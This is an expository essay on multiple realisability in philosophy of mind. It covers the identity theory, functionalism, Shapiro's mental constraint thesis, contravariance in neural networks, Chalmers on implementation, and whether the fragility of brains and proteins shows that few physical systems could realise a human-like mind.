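# Multiple realisability and the fragility of biological minds

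## What it means for a mind to be realised in different materials

Multiple realisability is the claim that the same kind of mental state could occur in systems of relevantly different physical kinds. The stock example is pain, which humans feel and octopuses very probably do too. Philosophers have argued for some sixty years over whether a robot or a creature from another planet might also feel it. The claim entered the philosophy of mind in the late 1960s as an objection to the view that mental states are brain states, and it persuaded most of the field. Some critics argue from biology that the human brain works under such tight physical constraints that few other systems, perhaps none, could do what it does. Whether this conflicts with multiple realisability depends on what each side means by "realise", "different" and "could".

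### The identity theory

U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart and Herbert Feigl introduced the identity theory in the mid-twentieth century. They held that every kind of sensation, and perhaps every kind of mental state, is identical to a particular kind of state or process in the nervous system. In the textbook example, which Levin repeats in her review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, nerve fibres that carry pain signals.

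Identity theorists modelled their claim that pain is a brain state on scientific discoveries, such as that water is H2O and that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Nobody could have discovered these identities just by reflecting on the words. Some philosophers objected that pain cannot be a brain state, because people can know that they are in pain while knowing nothing about their brains. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected the identity theory but defended it against this objection. In *The nature of mental states* (1975), the reprint of a paper from 1967, he pointed out that by the same reasoning heat could not be molecular motion, since people knew that stoves were hot long before they knew about molecules. He also credited the theory with removing the question of why pain accompanies a brain state, since the two would be the same thing.

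If two properties are identical, however, nothing could have one without the other. Having a mass of one kilogram, for example, is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* uses this comparison to show how strong the identity theorist's claim is. If pain is C-fibre firing, then no creature could be in pain without C-fibres that fire, and a single possible exception is enough to refute the claim.

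The theory concerns types of state, not particular occurrences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the string "1 1 2", which contains three numerals but only two types of numeral, to separate two doctrines that are easy to confuse. Someone can hold that every pain is a physical event and still deny that all pains are physical events of one type.

### Putnam's octopus

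According to Putnam, an identity theorist would have to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and in no creature that cannot feel pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of this state. If there are extraterrestrials who feel pain, the laws of nature must guarantee that they go into it as well.

Putnam conceded that pain might have the same physical correlate throughout the universe. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells but have nearly identical structures, and parallel evolution could conceivably do the same for pain. He called this an ambitious hypothesis, and observed that the identity theory needed even more, because it held that every psychological state is a brain state. A single psychological state that mammals and octopuses share, but that has a different physical correlate in each, would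 therefore refute the theory. Putnam suggested hunger, and thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case would be found, though this was an estimate and he offered no measurements.

Identity theorists could define hunger as being in either the mammal's condition or the octopus's, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. David Lewis gave a better answer in 1969. A lottery has only one winning number, yet that number can be 61 one week and 03 the next, because "winning" means winning in a given week. Likewise, pain may be one thing in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. Later reductionists pointed out that temperature is mean kinetic energy in a gas but something else in a solid and something else again in a plasma, yet physicists still regard its reduction as a triumph. Putnam's argument therefore threatens only the claim that a mental state such as pain is the same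 physical state in all creatures. Lewis could give up that claim without denying that octopuses feel pain, and his reply also allows for pain in machines.

### Role, realiser and grain

Putnam proposed replacing the identity theory with the view that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. This was an early form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. Damage to the body typically causes pain, which typically causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and crying out or nursing the injured part. This pattern of causes and effects is the role of pain, and whatever physical thing or process carries it out in a given creature is the realiser.

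Putnam borrowed the idea of a machine table from the theory of computation. A machine table is a list of instructions, one for each combination of internal state and sensory input. An entry might specify that if the system is in state S13 and receives input I7, it produces output O32 and enters state S3. Organisms don't behave this regularly, so Putnam let the entries give probabilities. The table defines S13 only by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, so S13 could be a pattern of firing neurons or a voltage in a circuit. On this account, being in pain means being in a physical state that has the role the table gives to pain, and that physical state can differ between systems.

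Putnam knew that this was too loose, because everything is an automaton of this sort under some description. He therefore required a particular kind of organisation, which should include something like an ordering of preferences, a capacity to learn from experience, and damage sensors whose signals rank very low in that ordering. He also ruled out any system whose parts have such an organisation themselves, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single subject of pain. Endicott similarly cautions in *Multiple Realizability* that some writers use "realise" for a mere mapping between the elements of two things. Such mappings are too easy to find to distinguish a genuine realisation from a simulated one, so the role has to consist of real causes and effects.

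Putnam's positive case rested on how people recognise mental states in animals. An observer counts an animal as thirsty because it seeks water and stops when it has drunk enough. Similar behaviour in two species is some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar chemistry. Functionalism itself does not specify what a mind must be made of, and Putnam remarked that a body with a soul, if there were such things, could also fit the functional description.

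The role of a watch is to keep time and display it to the wearer. A spring with a train of gears can play, or realise, that role, and so can a quartz crystal with a chip. How many other things can realise it depends on the grain of the description, meaning how finely one describes the function. A finer grain admits fewer realisers. An hourglass qualifies if the function is only to mark the passing of an interval, but not if it is to show the hour and minute on the wrist all day. Requiring a hand that sweeps round a dial also rules out a digital watch. The same issue is harder for minds, because people disagree about how much detail belongs to a mind's function.

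### Fodor and the special sciences

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended Putnam's argument from psychology to every science above physics, with economics as its main example. Gresham's law, popularly the rule that bad money drives out good, is a generalisation about monetary exchange. An exchange might involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Fodor granted that each exchange is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics. But a physical description covering all of them would be a long list of dissimilar alternatives, and it would not appear in any law of physics. Economists are not interested in monetary exchanges because of any physical property they share.

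Fodor argued against a strict notion of reduction, on which reducing psychology to neurology requires a bridge law pairing each psychological kind with exactly one neurological kind. These laws must cover every case that could arise, including cases that don't exist. Fodor thought it increasingly likely that the laws of nature allow automata with a psychology but no neurons, in which case the bridge laws fail. He added that if there can be one such automaton, there can probably be vast numbers, since "equivalent automata can be made out of practically anything", a point he credited to Putnam. This is a much broader claim than saying that pain occurs in two or three kinds of nervous system, including the octopus's, because it rules out hardly any material.

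### Three meanings of "possible"

A mental kind is multiply realised if different physical kinds realise it, and multiply realisable if they could. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates both ideas with memory. Humans remember using the hippocampus, bees use structures called mushroom bodies, and an implanted silicon chip might do the same job in future. If human and bee memory are the same kind of thing, then memory is already multiply realised. The chip illustrates only multiple realisability, because it is still hypothetical.

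"Could" can express stronger or weaker kinds of possibility. Something is conceivable if one can describe it without contradiction. It is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature permit it, and practically possible if people can bring it about with the knowledge, materials and energy available to them. A journey at twice the speed of light is conceivable but, according to present physics, nomologically impossible. A journey to the Moon was nomologically possible in 1900 but not practically possible, because nobody could have built the rocket then. Advances in technology change what is practically possible but not what is nomologically possible.

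"An artificial mind is possible" can mean at least three things: that such a mind is conceivable, that it is nomologically possible, or that there is a feasible way to build one. A novelist who writes a coherent story about a robot in pain gives some support to the first claim. The second requires grounds for thinking that some non-biological system could do whatever a mind requires under the physics we have, even if no one ever builds it. Evidence for a weaker claim is not thereby evidence for a stronger one. The early literature often imagined Martians with green slime in their heads, for example, but imagining them does not show what slime can do.

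The argument against the identity theory needs a possible exception, and the kind of possibility it needs depends on how strong an identity the theory asserts. The early identity theorists held that their identity claims were true by natural law, so the exception must be one that natural law allows. Many later metaphysicians came to think that identities hold with absolute necessity, and for them an exception in any possible world would be enough. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), the first book-length study of the subject, give little weight to imaginary cases. "Stories about Commander Data are not data," they write of the android in *Star Trek*. Umut Baysan objected that this leaves out the question many philosophers care about. Polger and Shapiro answered that a claim about what is possible needs evidence like any other, and that the best evidence would be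 plenty of actual cases.

### When a difference counts

Two human brains differ in countless ways, and so do two copies of the same watch. If every physical difference counted as a new realisation, multiple realisation would be everywhere and would prove nothing. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro therefore ask what kind of difference would be a problem for identity theory. They use the example of a corkscrew, which Shapiro introduced in a 2000 paper.

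A red-handled corkscrew and a black-handled one differ physically, but colour has no part in pulling corks, so nobody would call them two ways of being a corkscrew. A slightly longer handle does affect leverage, but small variations in length are normal among corkscrews of a single design. A waiter's corkscrew, with its one hinged lever, and the type with two levers that rise like arms remove corks by different mechanisms, so they are two realisations of one function.

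Polger and Shapiro turn these judgements into four conditions. For two sorts of thing, A and B, to be multiple realisers of a kind:

1. One scientific classification puts them together, as "corkscrew" does.
2. Another classification separates them, as an engineer's catalogue of lever mechanisms would.
3. The features that separate them in the catalogue are among those that make both of them corkscrews. Handle colour fails here.
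4. The difference between them is of another order than the variation found within the shared kind. A few millimetres of handle fail here.

In summary, they say the realisers must be the same but different, and "differently the same". In *On Multiple Realization*, on the Blog of the APA, they count digital and analogue watches as two realisations, but not two analogue watches whose minute hands differ in length. They exclude the hourglass because it is not enough like a watch.

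In Shapiro's view, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realisations, because both metals, unlike wax, are stiff enough to remove corks, and their other properties don't matter. A change of material is therefore not sufficient for a new realisation. Nor is it necessary, since two steel corkscrews can work by relevantly different mechanisms. On this view, a silicon device might have a mind without being an example of multiple realisation, if it did the relevant things in the same relevant way as brains do. In her objection to the book, Levin argues that if electronic circuits can count as relevantly like neurons, the standard of likeness is so liberal that one may as well speak of multiple realisation after all.

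Shapiro used the corkscrews to pose a dilemma. Two alleged realisers may share most of the properties that matter to the function, in which case they are not really different, or they may share few, in which case we can say little about them jointly except that both perform the function. All mousetraps can catch mice, for example, but that shared function doesn't support a science of mousetraps. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, replied that we should expect many real differences in nature, because natural selection retains whatever has the right effects, regardless of the structure that produces them. Most organisms carry hereditary information in DNA and some viruses carry it in RNA, while prions, which are proteins, pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Cognition is far more complicated than heredity, so Rosenberg expected its realisers to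 vary even more. He admitted that this evidence was indirect and that decisive evidence would have to come from detailed study of the brain.

Polger and Shapiro examined experiments in which researchers rerouted the visual nerve pathways of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could see, and philosophers welcomed this as vision in an auditory cortex. But the rewired ferrets did worse than normal ones on tests of visual discrimination, and their auditory cortex had taken on some of the structure of visual cortex. The rewired cortex thus resembled visual cortex to the extent that it performed the same function, and its remaining differences came with poorer vision.

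Some cases are harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes were a genuine case of multiple realisation, because they respond to different ranges of light, but their 2016 book treated the same pair as meeting all four conditions. Applying the conditions requires first deciding which function is in question and how finely to describe it. As for minds, Shapiro and Polger think that some psychological kinds are identical with neural kinds and that others may well have several realisers, and they regard the general thesis as much less secure than its reputation suggests.

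### The two claims

Writers on artificial minds often conflate intelligence, consciousness, human-likeness and personhood. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across a range of situations. A conscious system has experiences, so there is something it is like to be that system. A human-like mind resembles a human one across its abilities, feelings and ways of changing, not just in a few tasks. A person has a continuing life that it can understand as its own, and others can wrong it or hold it responsible. A chess program has a narrow range of the abilities that make up intelligence, and few people think it has any of the other three properties. An argument that a system made of a new material could have one of these properties does not by itself show that it could have another.

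Functionalists claim that a mind is a pattern of organisation, so a system made of another material but organised in the same way would have the same kind of mind. Their critics claim that few physical systems could perform a function as demanding as the human brain's. Shapiro's version, the mental constraint thesis, is that the laws of nature allow few ways to realise a human-like mind. These claims are compatible if functionalism only defines mental states and leaves open how many kinds of system can have them. But functionalists have usually gone beyond the definition, and Fodor and Shapiro hold conflicting views about what nature allows: Fodor expected to find equivalent minds in practically anything, while Shapiro, in a line that Rosenberg quotes, asked why anyone should be confident that there are "many truly distinct ways to build a mind".

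## The argument that demanding functions leave few realisers

Fewer designs will do for a watch that must keep working a hundred metres under water than for one that only has to keep time on dry land. The constraint argument extends this thought to minds:

1. A system has a human-like mind only if it meets a long list of requirements, F1 to Fn. It has to recognise objects in changing light, for example, and react to them within a fraction of a second.
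2. Each requirement rules out some of the physical systems that the laws of nature allow.
3. A realiser of a human-like mind has to meet all the requirements at once, so it must be a system that none of them rules out.
4. The requirements are so many and so exacting that few systems meet them all.
5. Therefore few physical systems could realise a human-like mind.

A functionalist can accept the first three steps, because a role is a list of requirements. Nearly all the dispute is about step 4.

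The formal core of the argument comes from set theory. Let S1 be the set of systems that meet requirement F1, S2 the set that meet F2, and so on. The systems that meet every requirement are the intersection S1 ∩ S2 ∩ … ∩ Sn. Adding a requirement means intersecting this with another set, which can remove members but never add any. Sometimes it removes none. For instance, requiring a wristwatch to weigh less than a car excludes nothing, because anything that can be worn on a wrist already weighs less than a car.

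This reasoning holds for corkscrews as well as minds, and it doesn't show how small the final set is. It also assumes a fixed range of candidates. Ten parts with ten settings each allow 10^10 arrangements, and a hundred such parts allow 10^100. Adding requirements while also considering larger systems may therefore leave more realisers than before.

### Rare, few, and few kinds

Suppose that there are thirty requirements, and that one design in ten meets any given requirement. Suppose also that the requirements are independent, so that meeting one makes a design no more or less likely to meet another. The fraction of designs that meets all thirty is then (1/10)^30, or 10^-30. Someone testing a billion random designs every second would need about 30 trillion years on average to find one that worked. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has counted the possible designs for a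 mind.

Realisers would then be very rare, but they might not be few. Suppose one design in 10^30 remains. If there were 10^100 designs to begin with, 10^70 would remain, which is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. If there were only 10^30 to begin with, we should expect about one to remain.

The number of designs doesn't determine the number of kinds either. No two human brains are the same atom by atom, so billions of designs for a human mind already exist at that level of detail. *The Multiple Realization Book* sets conditions for being different realisers, and ordinary variation of this sort does not meet them. The 10^70 surviving designs might likewise be small variations on one mechanism, or they might work by thousands of different mechanisms. Even if only two designs had survived, their mechanisms could differ as much as a spring and a quartz crystal.

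The arithmetic therefore supports only the conclusion that realisers are rare, in the sense that they make up a small proportion of the candidates. How many there are also depends on the number of candidates, and how many kinds there are depends on how much the realisers differ from one another. Multiple realisability requires only two kinds. Rarity makes realisers hard to find mainly when the search is blind. Hardly any arrangement of an airliner's parts will fly, but factories can build hundreds of airliners because they follow a design.

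Real requirements are seldom independent. The fraction of designs that meets the whole list is the fraction that meets F1, times the fraction of those that also meets F2, and so on. If designs that meet one requirement tend to meet the others, the later fractions are large. Suppose that one design in ten meets F1 and that each of the other 29 requirements rules out only a tenth of the remaining designs. About one design in 200 then meets the whole list, compared with one in 10^30 if the requirements were independent. In the extreme case, a single feature is enough to meet all thirty requirements, and one design in ten meets the whole list.

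Requirements can also conflict. Other things being equal, thick nerve fibres carry signals faster than thin ones but take up more room, so a brain that must be both fast and compact has fewer options than one would expect from the separate fractions. If two requirements exclude each other, no realisers are left. A long list of the things brains do therefore cannot establish step 4 unless one also knows how the items are related.

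### Shapiro's mental constraint thesis

In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) put the argument in an empirical form. His mental constraint thesis is that "few distinct kinds of brains" can really give rise to a psychology like ours (quoted in Man Without Qualities, *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies*, 2007). He was writing against the assumption that there are relatively few constraints on the brains and bodies that can realise minds. Most philosophers and cognitive scientists had assumed this since the late 1960s, according to the *Review of The Mind Incarnate by Lawrence A. Shapiro* (2004).

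Shapiro defined the rival thesis as the claim that a mind with the human psychological profile can be built in distinct ways. Both theses are about whole human-like minds, whereas Putnam's argument was about single states, such as hunger, in animals as unlike us as octopuses. An octopus could therefore share hunger with us even if every human-like mind needed a human-like brain.

Shapiro treated the two theses as hypotheses and asked which made the evidence more likely. Sirgiovanni's review of *The Mind Incarnate* explains how he thought their predictions would differ. If many different structures could support a human-like mind, someone who knew only what such a mind can do could not work out what its brain was like. If few structures could, that person should be able to infer a good deal about the brain from psychology alone. Someone who knows only that a device tells the time, for example,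 cannot infer whether it has gears. But an organ that forms a sharp image must have some means of directing light, such as a lens, a pinhole or a curved mirror, because there are few other optical means of forming one.

Shapiro's own examples of functions that constrain structure included image-forming eyes and homeostasis in mammals, the regulation that keeps conditions inside the body steady. He also discussed the brain's wiring, its components and how it arranges sensory information. Many sensory areas are laid out like maps, with neighbouring points on the skin or retina connected to neighbouring points in the brain. This keeps connections short between cells that have to compare their signals. He also considered myelin, the fatty sheath round many nerve fibres, which speeds up signals without requiring a much thicker fibre. A prediction of the sort he had in mind would be that any system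 with our powers of perception, and the same limits on speed and space, has maps of this kind.

He also argued from convergence, in which unrelated species evolve similar structures. If a problem had many good solutions, we should expect separate lineages to find different ones, so repeated convergence is evidence that there are few.

According to Sirgiovanni, Shapiro distinguished universal constraints, which follow from the laws of nature, from historical ones, which depend on what evolution had already produced, and he was mainly interested in the historical ones. Animal brains, unlike devices that people assemble in a factory, have to grow from a single cell, run on food and descend by small changes from earlier brains. Historical constraints may explain why animal brains resemble one another, but they can't show that the laws of nature allow few alternatives.

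The need to keep connections short is a better candidate for a universal constraint, because signals take time to travel and wires take up room in chips as well as in brains. But chip designers can meet this constraint in silicon, so it limits how a system is laid out without determining what it is made of.

The publisher describes the book's evidence as "significant - though far from decisive", and Shapiro concluded that multiple realisability was much less obvious than most philosophers assumed. Sirgiovanni found the discussion often "more evocative than convincing". She also reports that Shapiro saw the two theses as opposite ends of a continuum rather than as precise doctrines. He explained this with a morphospace, an imaginary space in which each point stands for a possible form. The question is then how much of this space human-like minds could occupy, and there is no sharp line between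 "few" regions and "many".

Other writers have stated the thesis more sharply. Sirgiovanni summarises it as the claim that there are "few ways to realize the mind", while Bauer (2013), in *Multiple Realizability, Constraints, and Identity*, words it as "only one way". If there are three ways, multiple realisability is true, and so is the mental constraint thesis as Sirgiovanni words it. On Bauer's wording, the thesis and multiple realisability can't both be true of the same minds, provided that "way" means the same thing in each. Yang and Li (2025), who use Shapiro's thesis as their framework, start by asking whether we could be made of Swiss cheese. One can answer no and still believe in several kinds of realiser.

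### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, arrived at a similar idea through artificial neural networks, computer models in which many simple units pass signals to one another. Under what they call the contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the smaller the set of systems that can do it. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. In their example, sorting photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories is much harder than telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. Many networks could tell the shapes apart, but only a small proportion of those could also sort the photographs.

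Cao and Yamins acknowledge that the principle is a tautology, since by their definition every solution to A is also a solution to B. They value it for its use in research. Experimenters often study a simplified task first, but many different systems can do a simple task, so a model's success at it is weak evidence that the model works like a brain. A realistic, difficult task excludes more of the wrong models. The principle would also help explain why networks trained only to recognise objects came to resemble parts of the visual brain.

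The definition covers fewer comparisons than the everyday word "harder". Some systems can play chess but not recognise faces, and others can do the reverse, so on this definition neither task is harder. Cao and Yamins also base their view that object recognition is difficult partly on researchers' many failed attempts at it. Those failures are some evidence that solutions are rare among the designs people tried, but they don't show how many solutions there are among untried designs.

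A smaller set of solutions is not necessarily more uniform. Suppose there are a hundred designs, 98 of them nearly identical and the other two unlike the rest and unlike each other. If a new requirement rules out all but those two, the average difference between solutions goes up. The claim that solutions to hard tasks resemble one another therefore needs support beyond the fact that there are few of them.

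Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer such a reason in *Contravariance Theory*, using theorems about layered networks. Each unit adds up its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, except for differences in scale.

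Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty for a given layer by m, the smallest number of units whose non-linear effect the layer must use to solve the task. Suppose the layer has d units, and two networks that solve the task are weakly aligned at that layer and the next. Under conditions that ensure the units are in use, at least m/d of the first network's units in that layer have a counterpart in the second network. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80 per cent must match.

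Another theorem assumes only that two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that they contain no redundant units, strong alignment extends back through the earlier layers. The exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible settings, just as a line drawn on a square takes up no area. There can still be infinitely many exceptions, as there are infinitely many points on the line.

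These results give a reason to expect similar solutions, but only among networks that already share a general design. Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether brains are minimal in the required sense and whether learning avoids the exceptional settings. Cao and Yamins had likewise stopped short of claiming that any task has a unique solution. They pointed out that nature may contain just one solution by historical accident, even if others would have worked equally well.

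The principle doesn't favour living tissue. It is meant to explain why the networks, which run on silicon, come to resemble brains. If it is right, the scarcity of solutions is a reason to expect some brain-like organisation outside brains, at least for tasks such as vision. But Cao and Yamins expect solutions to differ to the extent that the constraints on them do. Different materials work at different speeds, and evolution faces limits on energy and available proteins that a modeller doesn't.

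### Chalmers on complex automata

In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of functionalism, argued that a functional description rules out almost nothing. His argument can be illustrated with an automaton that alternates between state A and state B, and a rock that lies undisturbed for seven minutes. The rock's exact physical state is always changing. If we call all the states it passes through in the odd-numbered minutes A, and those in the even-numbered minutes B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton in this way. If that is true, and the right organisation is enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds.

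Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the rock only happens to go through the sequence. To realise an automaton, a system must be one that would go into B if it were in A, even if circumstances had been slightly different, and the same must hold for states that never come up. He admitted that this was not quite enough, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings still realises every automaton that takes no input. He concluded that automata of this sort are too simple to describe a mind, because their states have no parts.

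Chalmers proposed using combinatorial-state automata instead. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, each with its own value, and each component's next value can depend on all the others. A physical system that realises the automaton must have a separate region for each component. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) works through a case with a thousand components, each with ten possible values. There are 10^1000 possible overall states, and the rules assign each of them one of 10^1000 possible successors. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would obey all these rules is less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

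This calculation has the same form as the example with thirty requirements, but with 10^1000 of them. Chalmers concludes that "extremely few physical systems" will meet the conditions, but this rarity doesn't make such systems hard to build. An ordinary computer can store far more than a thousand digits and update them by any manageable rule that a programmer writes down, so people can make as many of these systems as they like, even though they are almost impossible to find among rocks and walls.

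The figure also applies to a single way of matching physical states to formal ones, and a large object allows a great many. Putnam's argument had relied on that freedom. Curtis Brown objects that combinatorial-state automata still have trivial realisations if they are finite and take no input. Chalmers described false realisations that his definition fails to exclude, in which every component records the whole previous state. With only three components, such a system would grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger in a hundred steps, so he doubted that it was physically possible. He left open how to improve the definition.

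Chalmers thinks that the right causal organisation is sufficient for a mind, and that neurons and silicon chips could both have it. His claim that few systems have this organisation is part of a defence of artificial minds, because he needs it to explain why computers could think when rocks can't.

### Does scarcity limit the material?

The constraints that Shapiro, Cao and Yamins, and Chalmers describe apply mainly to how a system works. They limit its material only indirectly, by ruling out any materials that can't support the required organisation, as wax is too soft for a corkscrew. To show that only living tissue could realise a human-like mind, one would have to identify something that the mind requires and explain why no other material can provide it. Showing that a mind has many requirements isn't enough, because all of them might be requirements on organisation.

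Shapiro doesn't count a change of material alone as a new realisation, so his thesis is compatible with a silicon mind. Even if there is only one way to realise a human-like mind, both neurons and chips might be able to implement it.

### Bauer's reply

Bauer argues that even the strongest form of the mental constraint thesis is compatible with the kind of multiple realisability that matters to whether psychology is reducible or autonomous. A science is autonomous in this sense if its kinds and laws do not reduce to those of a lower-level science such as neuroscience. If Bauer is right, Shapiro's evidence about brains has no bearing on whether psychology is autonomous.

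The theses could be compatible in at least two ways. First, they may be about different things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, Putnam's argument needs only the premise that some mental kinds have distinct physical realisers. Suppose that three mechanisms could support memory and three could support vision, but that only one of the nine combinations produced a human-like mind. Memory and vision would each be multiply realisable even though the human-like mind was not. Putnam's conclusion about octopuses and Bauer's claim would both still hold. However, this does less to protect human psychology from reduction, because a reductionist could accept that octopuses are different and still reduce human psychology to human neuroscience.

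The theses may also sort realisers differently. If neurons and chips can both implement the single workable organisation, there is one way to realise the mind in terms of mechanism but two in terms of chemistry. Fodor's obstacle to reduction then returns, because the physical description is again a list of dissimilar alternatives. Polger and Shapiro have an answer in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, where they argue that the "job description" of multiple realisation is to be incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind. A difference in chemistry that makes no relevant difference to the mechanism would not do that job.

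Bauer's claim fails if both theses are about human-like minds and the "ways" in the mental constraint thesis are the neural kinds that reduction requires. If only one neural kind could realise each part of a human-like mind, the bridge laws that Fodor expected to fail would hold without exception among human-like minds. The weaker wording, "few ways", damages Fodor's position less, but it still leaves him with only a short list of alternatives, which a reductionist could go through one by one, as physicists do with temperature in gases and solids.

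All this assumes that psychology's autonomy depends on multiple realisation. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) describe the multiple realisation argument as a general model for the autonomy of the special sciences, the sciences above physics. But according to Sirgiovanni, Shapiro had argued earlier, in *The Mind Incarnate*, that reduction need not conflict with autonomy. If he was right, psychology could keep its own concepts and laws even if every human-like mind had the same kind of brain.

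## Whether fragility shows that there are few alternatives

One reason to accept step 4 of the constraint argument, that few systems meet every requirement for a human-like mind, is that brains are easy to break. A few seconds without blood or a small dose of anaesthetic can make a person unconscious, and a single faulty gene can cause a severe mental disability. On this reasoning, if such slight changes ruin a brain, a device that differs from it in every part would have no chance, but this uses evidence about designs very close to a working brain to draw a conclusion about very different ones.

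### Near and distant designs

Fragility is the degree to which small changes to a working system destroy its function. Measuring it means deciding which changes count as small, trying them all, and finding the share that destroy the function. For example, if a bicycle lock has four dials of ten digits each, and a small change means turning one dial to a different digit, then each code has 36 neighbours that are one small change away, nine for each dial.

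An ordinary lock opens with only one code. All 36 neighbours of that code fail, so its fragility is 100 per cent. A lock that opens with any code whose digits add up to a multiple of ten, such as 1234, is equally fragile, because turning any one dial changes the total to one that fails. Yet 1,000 of the 10,000 possible codes open this lock, because for any first three digits, exactly one fourth digit makes the total right. A lock that opens with any code beginning with 7 also has 1,000 working codes, but its fragility is 25 per cent, because only the nine neighbours that change the 7 fail.

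Fragility and the number of solutions therefore don't determine each other. Low fragility guarantees some alternatives, because each slight variant that still works is one, but these may all be near-copies. High fragility means only that most near-copies fail.

Fragility can still be evidence about the rest of the possible designs. A near-copy of a working design has most of the working parts in place, so we would normally expect it to work more often than a design picked at random. If even near-copies usually fail, random designs probably fail almost always. The lock with the totals is an exception, because a random code has a one in ten chance of opening it while a near-copy of a working code never does. But this inference only supports the conclusion that working designs are a small proportion of all possible designs, not that there are few of them.

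### Proteins with many changes

Biologists can check this reasoning on proteins, because they can count the possible designs exactly and make huge numbers of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and most proteins must fold into a particular shape to work. A chain of 80 amino acids has 1,520 neighbours that differ from it at one position, 19 for each position.

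Guo, Choe and Loeb (2004), in *Protein tolerance to random amino acid change*, measured a protein's fragility by its "x factor", the probability that replacing one amino acid at random will inactivate the protein. They estimated it at about a third for a human enzyme that repairs DNA. If each further replacement were equally likely to inactivate the enzyme, about one variant in eight would still work after five replacements, and about one in sixty after ten.

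Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, studied a more delicate case, a small section of the signalling protein GRB2 that folds by itself. They calculated from earlier measurements of single replacements that about 98 per cent of variants with five random replacements would fail to fold, as would more than 99.9 per cent of those with ten. These figures alone give little reason to expect a working variant with twenty.

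The team then used the same kind of measurement to choose 34 replacements that the protein ought to tolerate together. These can be combined in 2^34, or about 17 billion, ways. Of the roughly 129,000 variants the team measured, 2,706 had more than 20 replacements and were still as abundant in cells as the original, as far as the test could tell. These variants differed from the original at over a third of its positions. Abundance is a sign that a protein folds and that the cell doesn't destroy it, but it doesn't prove that the protein still does its job.

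Most replacements make the folded shape a little less stable, and the protein has only a small margin of stability, so a few random replacements usually use it up. But some replacements barely affect stability, and the effects largely add up, so the protein can tolerate many of these at once. A model that did little more than add up the effects of single replacements explained half of the variation among the heavily altered variants. Information about small changes was thus a fair guide to large ones, and it led to working variants far from the original sequence. An engineer can use such information to choose changes that the protein is likely to tolerate.

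A whole system can also tolerate damage to its parts. Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, measured the effects of 563,534 variants in 522 protein domains, which are sections of protein that fold independently. Of the 322 variants that clinical databases class as harmless or probably harmless, 40 per cent made the domain measurably less stable, and 16 per cent made it much less stable. A mutation can therefore damage a molecule without making anyone ill, so the fragility of a brain can't be worked out from the fragility of its proteins alone.

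### Searching among random proteins

The variants of GRB2 all started from a protein that already worked, whereas Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, started from random sequences. They made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each a random sequence of 80 amino acids, and looked for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. They attached each protein to the RNA that encoded it, ran the mixture through a column containing fixed ATP, kept the proteins that stuck, and used their RNA to make more of them. After eight rounds, 6.2 per cent of the proteins in the mixture bound to the column. Among them were four new ATP-binding proteins that appeared unrelated to one another or to any known protein.

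Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports the resulting estimate that about one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP. At that rate, the original mixture should have contained about 60 binders. Keefe and Szostak recovered four, so the estimate is right only if the procedure lost most of them. That is plausible because the mixture starts with very few copies of each protein.

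There are 20^80 possible chains of 80 amino acids, or about 10^104. If one in 10^11 binds ATP, about 10^93 of them do. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so there would be about ten trillion possible ATP-binding proteins for every atom.

The mixture contained only a tiny fraction of the 10^104 possibilities, but a small fraction can still be informative, just as a random poll of a thousand voters is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. Brem raises the more serious problem that the binders from the first eight rounds seemed to use their attached RNA to hold the ATP, so 10^11 proteins without RNA might not include even one that works. The best binder appeared only after further mutation and selection, and *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* notes that it stays folded and dissolved only with plenty of ATP around.

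Binding to a small molecule is also a relatively easy task for a protein. Brem gives the estimate as the rate for "any given biological activity", but the experiment tested only one activity, and proteins that speed up a difficult chemical reaction are probably much rarer. But even if only one chain in 10^60 could perform some harder task, 10^44 chains could perform it.

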